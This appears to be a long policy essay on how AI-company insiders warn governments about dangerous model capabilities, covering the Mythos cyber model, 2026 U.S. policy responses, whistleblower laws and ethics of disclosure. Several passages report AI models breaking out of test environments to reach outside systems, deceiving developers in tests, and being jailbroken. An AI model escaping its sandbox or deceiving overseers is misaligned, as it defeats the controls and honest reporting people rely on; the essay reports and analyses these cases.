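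Officials imposed the restriction because they feared that hostile users would get past the safeguards, and they barred foreigners but not Americans from using the models. On 26 June they let Anthropic return Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June they lifted the controls. None of the measures between April and July limited the training of stronger models, as a government that wanted to slow AI down would have done.

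The episode left the government with more access to Anthropic's models than before. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its frontier models to test before release. He points out that a company about to sell shares could hardly risk officials switching off its products again. The order of 2 June had made such access voluntary, but Anthropic had good reason to grant it, because officials had tried to influence who its customers were and had shown that they could shut its best models down. Officials thus had some of the control that nationalisation would have given them, although Anthropic still owned the models and ran the research.

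### What the warning changed

The table sorts these steps by their likely effect. "Restriction" means a limit on who may use a model. The last column is a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the spring of 2026 without the announcement.

| 2026 | What officials did | Kind of response | Because of the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Warned bank chiefs | Mitigation | Yes |
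| April | Sought Mythos for civilian agencies | Mostly mitigation | Yes |
| April onwards | Used Mythos at the NSA | Mitigation, militarisation or both | Partly |
| Late April | Opposed access for about 70 more organisations | Restriction | Yes |
| 2 June | Signed Order 14409 | Mitigation | Mostly |
| 5 June | Signed the memorandum on military and intelligence use | Militarisation and faster adoption | Probably only a little |
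| 12–30 June | Imposed export controls | Restriction | Partly |

On this reading, the steps most closely tied to the warning were defensive, and the most military ones originated in earlier policy. That is fairly good news for people who advise insiders to tell officials about AI risk. The NSA's role is uncertain and could change this assessment. If the agency quietly used Mythos to break into Chinese networks, that might worsen the race more than a voluntary testing scheme calms it.

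Much of the mitigation also didn't depend on officials. Anthropic had chosen its partners before the government acted, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it says many of them now use Mythos to write patches as well as find flaws. Checking, disclosing and fixing the flaws had become the slow part of the work. A company can arrange such help because it controls the model. The engineer in the power-grid case could describe the danger to officials, but she couldn't give anyone a tool to fix it.

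### How rivals reacted

In Ding's model of warnings, a rival has to guess from a warning whether the sender is ahead. Anthropic's rivals did not have to guess, because it published test scores showing that Mythos beat every earlier model at a range of coding tasks. Yet there is little sign that this made American rivals speed up their work. By late April federal agencies were testing other companies' advanced cyber models alongside Mythos, and those companies must have started work on them well before the announcement. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, had said that Mythos was not a "special model" and that competitors would have similar ones within months.

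OpenAI and Google accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" terms, though both say their agreements respect the two limits Anthropic had insisted on. They were responding more to the contract dispute than to the warning. In June both companies called Trump's order an important step, but the order was voluntary, so praising it committed them to little.

Allied governments mostly wanted to examine the model. Britain's AI Security Institute had access to it, and British counterparts of the NSA said they could use it through the institute. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues) describes British testing before release as voluntary too, but better established than the American scheme. The European Union already had binding rules for AI, and the European Commission was in talks with Anthropic about models the company had not yet released in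 Europe. None of this looks like a race, although a British intelligence agency might have had the same mixed motives as the NSA.

There is very little evidence on China. Clark expected openly downloadable Chinese models to match Mythos in 12 to 18 months, and Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Nextgov that China would weaponise such models once it had them. Both were forecasting, and Chinese laboratories were trying to catch up in any case. On 24 June, Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) analysed Trump's order and memorandum for Chinese readers. As an academic commentary, it shows which documents Chinese experts were studying, but not what the Chinese government decided. The memorandum promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. An official in Beijing deciding whether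 to speed up would probably have found that promise more alarming than a list of old software flaws.

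## Public warnings by AI staff and the official answers, August–November 2026

Anthropic's leaders briefed officials about Mythos before telling the public. Later in 2026, some of the people who build such models warned the public directly. Their warnings are an imperfect test of public warnings as an alternative to confidential reports, because their own chief executives were calling for a slowdown at the same time.

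### Private talks in August

Officials had already received many warnings. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that models they were testing had gained access to real computer systems without permission. At the end of July, more than 1,000 people in the industry, including Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

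The White House first dealt with the matter in private. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures. Lawmakers called the administration's strategy "ad-hoc", and the companies were pitching ideas that would let them keep their federal contracts. Officials had learned of a danger and started work on it, which is roughly what people hope for when they advise insiders to report in confidence. But nobody outside the talks could judge whether the measures were any good.

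Secrecy was still a problem in October. Order 14409 had made government testing voluntary in June, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a "de facto" licensing system for AI models under a framework that the administration had not published. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Mythos, might not get to test Mythos's successors.

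### A resignation in public

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought agreements between American companies to limit their pace had become more achievable, but that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

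Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly agreed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% and admitting that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. He called the danger from current models low.

Coxon's posts describe no test result, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate that nobody can check. But both men are good witnesses to what people inside the companies believe. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers express fear in private but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic when he backed Coxon, who had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives.

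Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about danger to make their products look powerful. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies often pay lobbyists to push for the opposite of what they say in public. OpenAI, for example, had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. This is good reason to distrust a company's warning, but less reason to distrust a researcher who has just resigned.

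Rivals learned little from Coxon's posts, which contained no technical details. They learned far more about who was ahead from OpenAI, which in the same few days released a powerful new model and announced that a stronger, unreleased one had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The engineer with the power-grid model could not publish her finding as safely as Coxon published his posts.

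### "We can't pause"

On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead on AI.

Bessent probably wasn't replying to Coxon, although it sounds that way. He was speaking at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news site. According to a Chinese-language report, 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026), his remark about China pulling ahead answered a question about local opposition to data centres. He had also made the argument before, as Seth (2026) reported in June in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

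So Coxon's warning did not create this argument for racing, and Bessent would presumably have given the engineer the same answer in private. Bessent said outright that he expects China not to stop. In RAND's model, both countries keep hurrying because each expects this of the other. To change his mind, an insider would need evidence that China might stop, which staff at an American AI company rarely have.

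### Trump's "AI Force"

Soon after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman said OpenAI would also welcome a slower pace. President Trump called the warnings a "HOAX". On 19 September, he announced that he would create an "AI Force" to watch for the bad aspects of AI, according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). He compared it to the Space Force, the branch of the armed forces created in his first term. He also promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry, and said existing criminal and civil law could deal with any harm.

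This is the easiest official answer to tie to the warnings, because Trump dismissed them in the same post. But he was probably responding to the chief executives more than to Coxon.

Some people in Washington took the proposal as a reason to speed up. The journalist Ken Klippenstein, who doubts that AI will cause an apocalypse, collected reactions to it in *Trump Announces New “AI Force”* (2026). Rich McCormick, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, welcomed the idea, saying "China is moving fast. America needs to move faster." Guillaume Verdon, who runs an AI hardware company, wanted work on AI for cyber and biological defence to require security clearances. An unnamed industry representative feared that the Pentagon would try to dominate AI.

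The warnings about danger had thus prompted an answer from the president, which in turn led Congressman McCormick to call for moving faster. Karnofsky worried about this outcome, although McCormick may well have wanted that already.

### An accord and a threat

On 29 September Trump signed two documents. One was an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The order did not change how anyone builds or tests AI models.

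The other was a two-page accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
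- An independent outside auditor checks it as well.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

These safeguards would be useful if companies carried them out, and OpenAI had opposed state proposals to require outside audits. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Its wording about hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta publicly disclosed that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Those disclosures probably influenced the text more than Coxon's posts, which did not ask for audits.

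On 4 October the AI Force became the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials rather than a branch of the military. Its stated purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair.

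The White House's AI task force began more cautiously than its purpose suggests. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that on 15 October it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its leaders told companies they would not tolerate late incident reports, but that the meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

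The next day Michael gave the interview reported in The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he said Anthropic had refused in June to pull back a model that someone had jailbroken, and that the government imposed export controls within two hours. Michael is not a neutral witness, since he also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

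His threat had little to do with the staff warnings. The June controls were his precedent, and a White House official had already named export controls as a possible penalty. It also targeted companies that failed to cooperate with the government, which could include a careful company that refused an official's request.

Michael was suspicious of AI companies that ask for regulation. He said they were asking the government to stop them from doing something dangerous so that rivals would not do it first. A chief executive who warns officials in private may face the same suspicion. A researcher who has resigned is less likely to face it, because he no longer has a product to protect.

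### A ban, a hotline and two appeals

The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said that "the very people building this technology" admitted it could threaten humanity's future, and promised a bill. He and Representative Greg Casar unveiled it on 23 September. Their staff had probably started writing it before the posts, since two weeks is very little time to design a new government department, but Coxon may have affected the timing. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) names current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill.

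*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence broadly, including systems that match human abilities across many tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so, so some existing models might count.

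The bill is not law and is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, it could not stop China. It would commit the United States to seeking international agreements and using export controls, which only partly answers Bessent's objection.

In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, though Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might make America lose its lead. Diplomats had probably begun work on the system before Coxon resigned. On 10 November, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Nine weeks earlier he had said that China would not pause, and he may still have believed that, since neither measure requires anyone to slow down. But sharing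 test methods and news of accidents builds some of the common knowledge of risk that Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for cooperation.

Two international appeals in November were broader but had no legal force. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Later that month, Al Jazeera reported, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, though he cannot compel them to do so. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that technology executives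 had urged the UN in September to act, so Guterres's call followed requests from the heads of companies as well as warnings from their staff.

### The November report

Mills's Axios report, published on 24 November, described staff who thought unreleased models were unsafe to release. It drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

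The sources are anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common these views are among thousands of staff. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied the problem. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

The report says some people want companies to keep their most capable models for internal use and let outsiders benefit through narrower products. This would keep the models away from criminals, but it could also make the race harder to stop by hiding each company's progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, hidden progress makes restraint harder. Anthropic's spokesperson gave another objection, that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company still uses it.

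### What publicity added

The public warnings gave legislators people they could quote. A senator cannot cite a secret briefing in a speech or list an anonymous official as a supporter. The warnings also showed how frightened some staff were, which the companies' more careful public statements had partly hidden.

The warnings' effect on voters is harder to judge. A hundred million people may have seen Coxon's posts, but nobody knows how many believed them or voted differently in November because of them. The atomic scientists who campaigned in 1945 had a president willing to sign the law they wanted. Trump has called the AI warnings a hoax, so supporters of a ban would probably need a different president or enough votes to override his veto.

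Some people, including McCormick, also used the publicity to argue for speed, but the administration's main argument about China predated the September warnings. No official answer between August and November ordered anyone to build AI faster or slowed the training of stronger models. OpenAI itself halted training for two weeks in August, before Coxon spoke.

The engineer could say in public, as Coxon did, that staff at her company fear its next model, without mentioning power grids. But nobody could patch a grid with that information, so she would still have to give someone the details in private.

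## Laws that channel reports to the state, and what the state may do with them

American law pushes the engineer towards officials and away from journalists. If she tells a reporter how the model attacks power grids, her company can sue her for revealing trade secrets, and prosecutors might charge her. LawAI explains that a 2016 federal law gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only if they are reporting a suspected violation of law. Training a model that can black out a city may not break any law, so even a private report to an official could fall outside the immunity.

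Newer laws and bills try to protect people who report dangers as well as crimes. The table compares the three main channels as of late 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Office tool and Whistleblower Directive | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Tool opened in November 2025; directive covers breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 | Not law |
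| Who has protection | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Staff, contractors, former staff and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | A catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a serious danger, or weak security against theft |
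| Which officials they may tell | State attorney general or any federal authority | AI Office or national authorities | Regulators, law enforcement or Congress |
| Must officials reply? | No | National authorities must, usually within three months | No |
| Protection for going public | None | In the cases that Article 15 lists | None |

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives its special protection only to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer probably counts because she tests models, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not have. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that an early version also covered contractors, but late amendments narrowed the group. An outside tester who saw the same result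 as the engineer would not have this protection.

The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. An attack on a power grid that a model carries out unaided could easily qualify. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

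But the definition leaves out risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If the Pentagon took the engineer's model and lawfully prepared to use it against foreign grids, SB 53 would probably not protect a report about the danger of that use, so she is safer warning officials about her company than warning anyone about the government's own plans.

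Other employees in California can still use an older law, which protects reports of any legal violation. SB 53 expanded what they can report under that law by creating new duties for companies. For example, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and it excludes cases where a model deceives its developer during a test designed to provoke deception.

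The attorney general need not reply, investigate or explain after receiving the engineer's report. A large developer, by contrast, must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must send the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation.

Her report is exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist can't get it through a records request. The attorney general may still pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, including agencies such as the NSA. He must "strongly consider" risks to national security and trade secrets when he does so, but he doesn't need her consent, and the law doesn't limit how a federal agency may use the report.

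Engineers in Illinois are better off in one respect, because the state's law sets no 50-casualty threshold for protection. LawAI notes that it protects any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to health or safety.

### The federal bill

Republican and Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect contractors and former employees and would void any contract that waived its protections. An employer who punished a whistleblower would have to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages.

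The bill protects a report that somebody failed "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, which is not quite the same as protecting a warning about the danger itself. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company that finds its new model can plan crippling cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, and misrepresents the test results. An employee who reported that would have a strong claim to protection. But the engineer discovered the danger during a training run, and her managers could say they were still deciding how to respond. She would need a reasonable belief that finishing the run was itself a failure to respond appropriately.

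The bill would more easily cover a report of weak security, because it separately covers any lapse that could let somebody steal advanced AI. Aschenbrenner's memo about Chinese theft would have matched that wording. He expected fears of such theft to draw the state into running AI development, so the kind of report the bill covers most clearly might well lead to more government control.

Congress had not passed the bill by the autumn of 2026. In June its main sponsors offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this the bill's best chance of reaching a vote. The Senate then failed to bring the defence bill to the floor, by 50 votes to 46. Negotiators may now work from the committee's version, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors the federal government.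 They could still add the protections, but the amendment is not automatically included. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September.

Federal whistleblower law may already protect some AI staff without their knowing it. It covers employees of federal contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety to an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other officials. OpenAI, Google and xAI all hold Pentagon contracts. But it is unclear whether a court would apply the law to a report about a model that the company had not sold to the government, and few engineers would want to be the first to test this in court.

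Federal agencies also pay for some reports, mainly of fraud and other misconduct. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) found that the SEC awarded only $60 million in the 2025 financial year, a steep fall. An insider could use this route if their company had lied to investors about a dangerous model, but not if it had told the truth.

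### When Europe lets an insider go public

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 also favors reporting to officials but plans for the possibility that they will fail. It covers people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work, including contractors, trainees and job applicants. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that the EU also opened a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. Anonymous senders can receive updates and answer questions through the tool.

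National authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days. They must follow it up, and tell the sender within three months what they have done or plan to do. In justified cases they can take six. Article 15 of the directive then protects a person who goes public in any of these situations:

- The person reported to the authorities, directly or after trying the employer, and they took no appropriate action in the time allowed.
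- The person has reasonable grounds to think that the breach may be an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible.
- The person has reasonable grounds to think that reporting to the authorities would bring retaliation or stand little chance of success, for example because officials may destroy evidence, be colluding with the company or be involved in the breach themselves.

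Suppose an engineer in Paris reports to the national authority on 1 March that her company is hiding a serious risk from regulators. If the authority hasn't taken appropriate action by early June, she can go to a newspaper, and her employer can't lawfully punish her for it. If she believes on reasonable grounds that the company's AI model will attack a power grid next week, she can go to the newspaper without reporting to officials first.

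The word "appropriate" matters a great deal if a government wants the model for itself. The directive's preamble ties it to checking the allegation and ending the breach. An authority that responded to the engineer's report by helping its army acquire the model would have acted without ending the breach, so on a plain reading she could then publish. No court seems to have ruled on anything like this, and she would learn whether her reading was right only after she had lost her job and sued.

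Article 15 has large gaps in its coverage of AI. It applies to breaches of EU law, and the AI Act mostly excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, and systems for purely military use. A dangerous result in an unfinished training run may therefore breach no EU law. The directive also leaves national rules on classified information unchanged. The response deadlines bind national authorities, and it is less clear what deadline applies when someone reports to the AI Office, an EU body. An American engineer working for an American company in San Francisco would probably gain nothing from these rules.

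The article bars her employer from retaliating, but publication can still endanger others, because a rival or a criminal can read what she publishes. She keeps her immunity only for disclosures she reasonably thought necessary to reveal the breach, so she has both a legal and a moral reason to leave out the attack method.

### What American law offers instead

The United States has no general equivalent for people who work at AI companies. SB 53 lists officials and people inside the company as recipients of reports, but not journalists. Bullock and Arnold say that the federal bill would probably not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups either. They see a good reason for this, since a very broad law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor. But it means that if officials ignore an American insider, the law never lets her take her warning to someone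 else.

Federal employees have protection closer to that of Article 15. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, learned that his agency planned to take marshals off long flights during a hijacking alert. He complained to a supervisor and then to an inspector general's office, which told him nothing could be done, so he told a reporter. Members of Congress protested and the agency dropped the plan. It later fired him, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the whistleblower law covered his disclosure. He had taken the steps Article 15 describes, although American law did not require them.

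MacLean won because no statute specifically prohibited his disclosure and the information was not classified. If either had been different, he would have lost.

### Once the test is classified

The engineer might be invited to help with the classified tests of cyber models that Trump's order of June 2026 set up. She would need a security clearance and would have to sign a lifelong promise to keep classified information secret. If the tests showed that her model could black out a whole region, telling a journalist would cost her the clearance and probably her job, and could send her to prison. She couldn't even tell her chief executive unless he was cleared and officials agreed that he needed to know.

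Officials normally can't classify what she found in her company's own laboratory before the tests, because President Obama's 2009 order on classification covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. But if she later said in public that the model could break into power grids, she would look like she was leaking the government's result, so a cautious lawyer would tell her to say nothing. An insider who thinks she may want to speak later should therefore write up her own findings, with dates, before she accepts a clearance. She might also ask whether a colleague could do the classified work.

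A cleared insider can still go to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside a government agency. Under a 1998 law covering intelligence agencies, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether a complaint about an "urgent concern" is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the insider may go to the committees herself, but she must tell the agency first and follow its security instructions.

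This route fits misconduct by spies much better than danger from AI. An urgent concern has to involve a serious problem in an intelligence activity, and differences of opinion about public policy don't count. It might qualify if the NSA secretly kept thousands of software flaws in breach of its own rules, but it might not if the NSA knew a company had trained a dangerous model and did nothing. The law covers intelligence contractors as well as staff, but an engineer whose company had lent its model voluntarily might be neither.

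The head of an agency can also block a complaint that should reach Congress. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not send it to Congress by the seven-day deadline, because government lawyers advised that it was not an urgent concern under the law. The committees learned of the complaint because the inspector general told them it existed. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, which may make others more hesitant to alert Congress in this way.

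Congressional committees can call witnesses in secret and cut off an agency's money, so they are probably the best recipients a cleared insider has left. But secrecy rules bind their members too. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the intelligence committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how their government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he could not say what the interpretation was. The public found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents to journalists.

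### China's 48-hour rule

Software security shows what can happen when a state insists on hearing of a danger first. Since September 2021, companies that sell software and network equipment in China have had to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of them. The rule restricts publishing flaws before a patch exists and bans sharing details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. On paper, it is a mitigation measure that gives companies a deadline and keeps flaws from criminals until they are fixed.

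The government soon showed that it expected to be told first. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, a piece of free software inside millions of systems, and reported it to the volunteers who maintained the software and could fix it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months for not reporting the flaw to the ministry promptly.

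Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in *Sleight of Hand* (Atlantic Council, 2023) that the ministry shares the reports with a national cybersecurity centre, whose partners include a branch of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws, and thought the new rule was a likely reason.

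There is good evidence that the reports reach the state, largely from Chinese organisations' own documents, but much weaker evidence that they led to attacks. Nobody has publicly traced a particular flaw from a compulsory report to an attack, and Chinese hackers were already skilled at finding flaws before 2021. The timing Microsoft reported is consistent with the rule having an effect, but also with a larger hacking budget.

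In an older, more direct case, a Chinese researcher won a hacking contest in Chengdu in November 2018 with a way to take over an iPhone. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that somebody had used almost the same method to spy on Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaws in January 2019. The researcher denied giving the method to the government. The contest predates the reporting rule, but the case makes the suspicion about the rule more reasonable.

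Democracies are also collecting more of this information. Since September 2026 the EU has required makers of digital products to report flaws within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already using, which are worth much less to a spy. In the US, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a proposal that would have the defence secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would create a voluntary programme and a national database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. An insider worried about militarisation should prefer the second bill, although a civilian database can also be shared or stolen.

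### Who passes the warning on

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, proposed in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) that a government coordinator pass serious reports to defenders. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. Ideally, the engineer's report would reach the grid operators within days.

The coordinator chooses who receives a report, and that choice determines what sort of channel this is. The NSA would count as a defender despite its offensive work, so a coordinator who sent it the report would be following the scheme. The proposal advises the government to signal peaceful intentions, but this would help only if rivals could check them. A stronger safeguard would be a rule that anyone who receives a report of a software flaw must tell the software's maker by a fixed date. The NSA would resist such a rule because it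 would lose some useful secrets.

The opposite risk is that the state shelves a report, and at least one AI case is well documented. In October 2024 NIST helped run an exercise at a security conference in Virginia, where researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by spreading misinformation or leaking personal data. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had written up the results by the end of the Biden administration but never published them. People involved said officials feared a clash with the incoming administration.

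That exercise didn't involve an insider's warning about a catastrophe, and dozens of participants already knew roughly what it had found. Still, the case shows that officials can withhold a safety finding just because they expect their next boss to dislike it, without classifying it or deciding that it is false.

Nobody knows how many confidential reports about AI have ended the same way. AIWI found more than 70 whistleblowing cases about AI safety or large technology companies, and published 22 of them. In most of the named cases, insiders first complained within the company and went to regulators, legislators or the public when that failed. All the named cases had some effect on the company, but AIWI could find only cases that had become public, so its collection would not include reports that officials quietly acted on or ignored.

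California may soon produce the first official figures on warnings from AI employees. Starting in 2027, its attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an annual, anonymised summary of the reports these employees make under SB 53. The summary need not include reports that the attorney general has not reviewed.

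## When a report to officials discharges the insider's duty

An insider can follow every law on reporting and still not have done enough. To discharge a duty is to do so much that morality requires nothing further on that matter. People who advise insiders to tell officials, and nobody else, usually assume that the report does this by itself. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who learns through their work of strong evidence of a grave danger must help to prevent it, if they can do so at a cost they can reasonably bear.
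2. Officials have the authority and the means to prevent it.
3. So an insider who tells officials has done enough.

The argument's first step, that the insider has a duty to act, is hard to reject. A passer-by who sees a child drowning has to do something, and an insider who helped to build a dangerous machine has at least as strong a reason to. People can still disagree about how good the evidence must be and how much the insider must risk.

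The second step holds for only some dangers. Officials can make a grid operator patch its software. They can perhaps stop a company from training a model that hides its intentions from testers, but no agency knows how to make such a model honest.

The third step doesn't follow from the other two. Shouting to a lifeguard is usually enough because lifeguards usually respond, but a swimmer whose lifeguard ignores the shout has to try something else. The argument needs another premise, either that officials will probably use the report to reduce the danger, or that the insider is no longer responsible for what they do with it. The first is a prediction, which proved true for Meselson's papers on germ weapons but false for the British report that Briggs locked in his safe. The second is a moral claim, and if it were true, the insider wouldn't need to predict how officials would use the report.

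### Three accounts of whistleblowing

The American business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known test with cases in mind such as the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Under the test, which Lee quotes in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, an engineer may go public about a product if the harm would be serious, she has told her superiors, and she has tried every channel in the company, including the board. She is obliged to do so only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and "strong evidence that making the information public will in fact prevent" the harm.

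De George was writing about warning the public, but his last condition applies just as well to warning officials. It would oblige the engineer to tell an agency only if she had strong evidence that telling it would work. That is too much evidence to require. Meselson had none when he began arguing against germ weapons. When a catastrophe is possible, even a one-in-ten chance of preventing it seems a good enough reason to speak, provided that speaking is unlikely to make things worse.

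In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Michael Davis argues that the standard theory doesn't fit what real whistleblowers do. The engineer Roger Boisjoly, for example, argued against launching the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. He later testified about it, after seven astronauts had died and it was too late to prevent the harm he had warned of. Davis instead bases the duty on complicity. An engineer must reveal a serious wrong to the public, or to a suitable representative of the public, if her own work will contribute to it unless she does. Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing* distinguishes this concern with guilt from the harm-preventing view, which justifies whistleblowing when it sets off events that prevent serious harm.

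Ceva and Bocchiola (2019), in *Theories of whistleblowing*, distinguish between whistleblowing as an extraordinary act of conscience and as an ordinary duty within an organisation, which lets the organisation correct itself. Their book *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?* argues that a lone act of dissent may deserve praise but isn't a duty, and that the duty belongs to people in an institution who have to answer to one another for how they use their positions. *Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption* (2024) objects that whistleblowing should remain a last resort and not become common practice.

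None of these accounts was written for a government that might want the dangerous technology. The table extends them to that case.

| | Officials ignore the report | Officials bury it | Officials use it to speed up |
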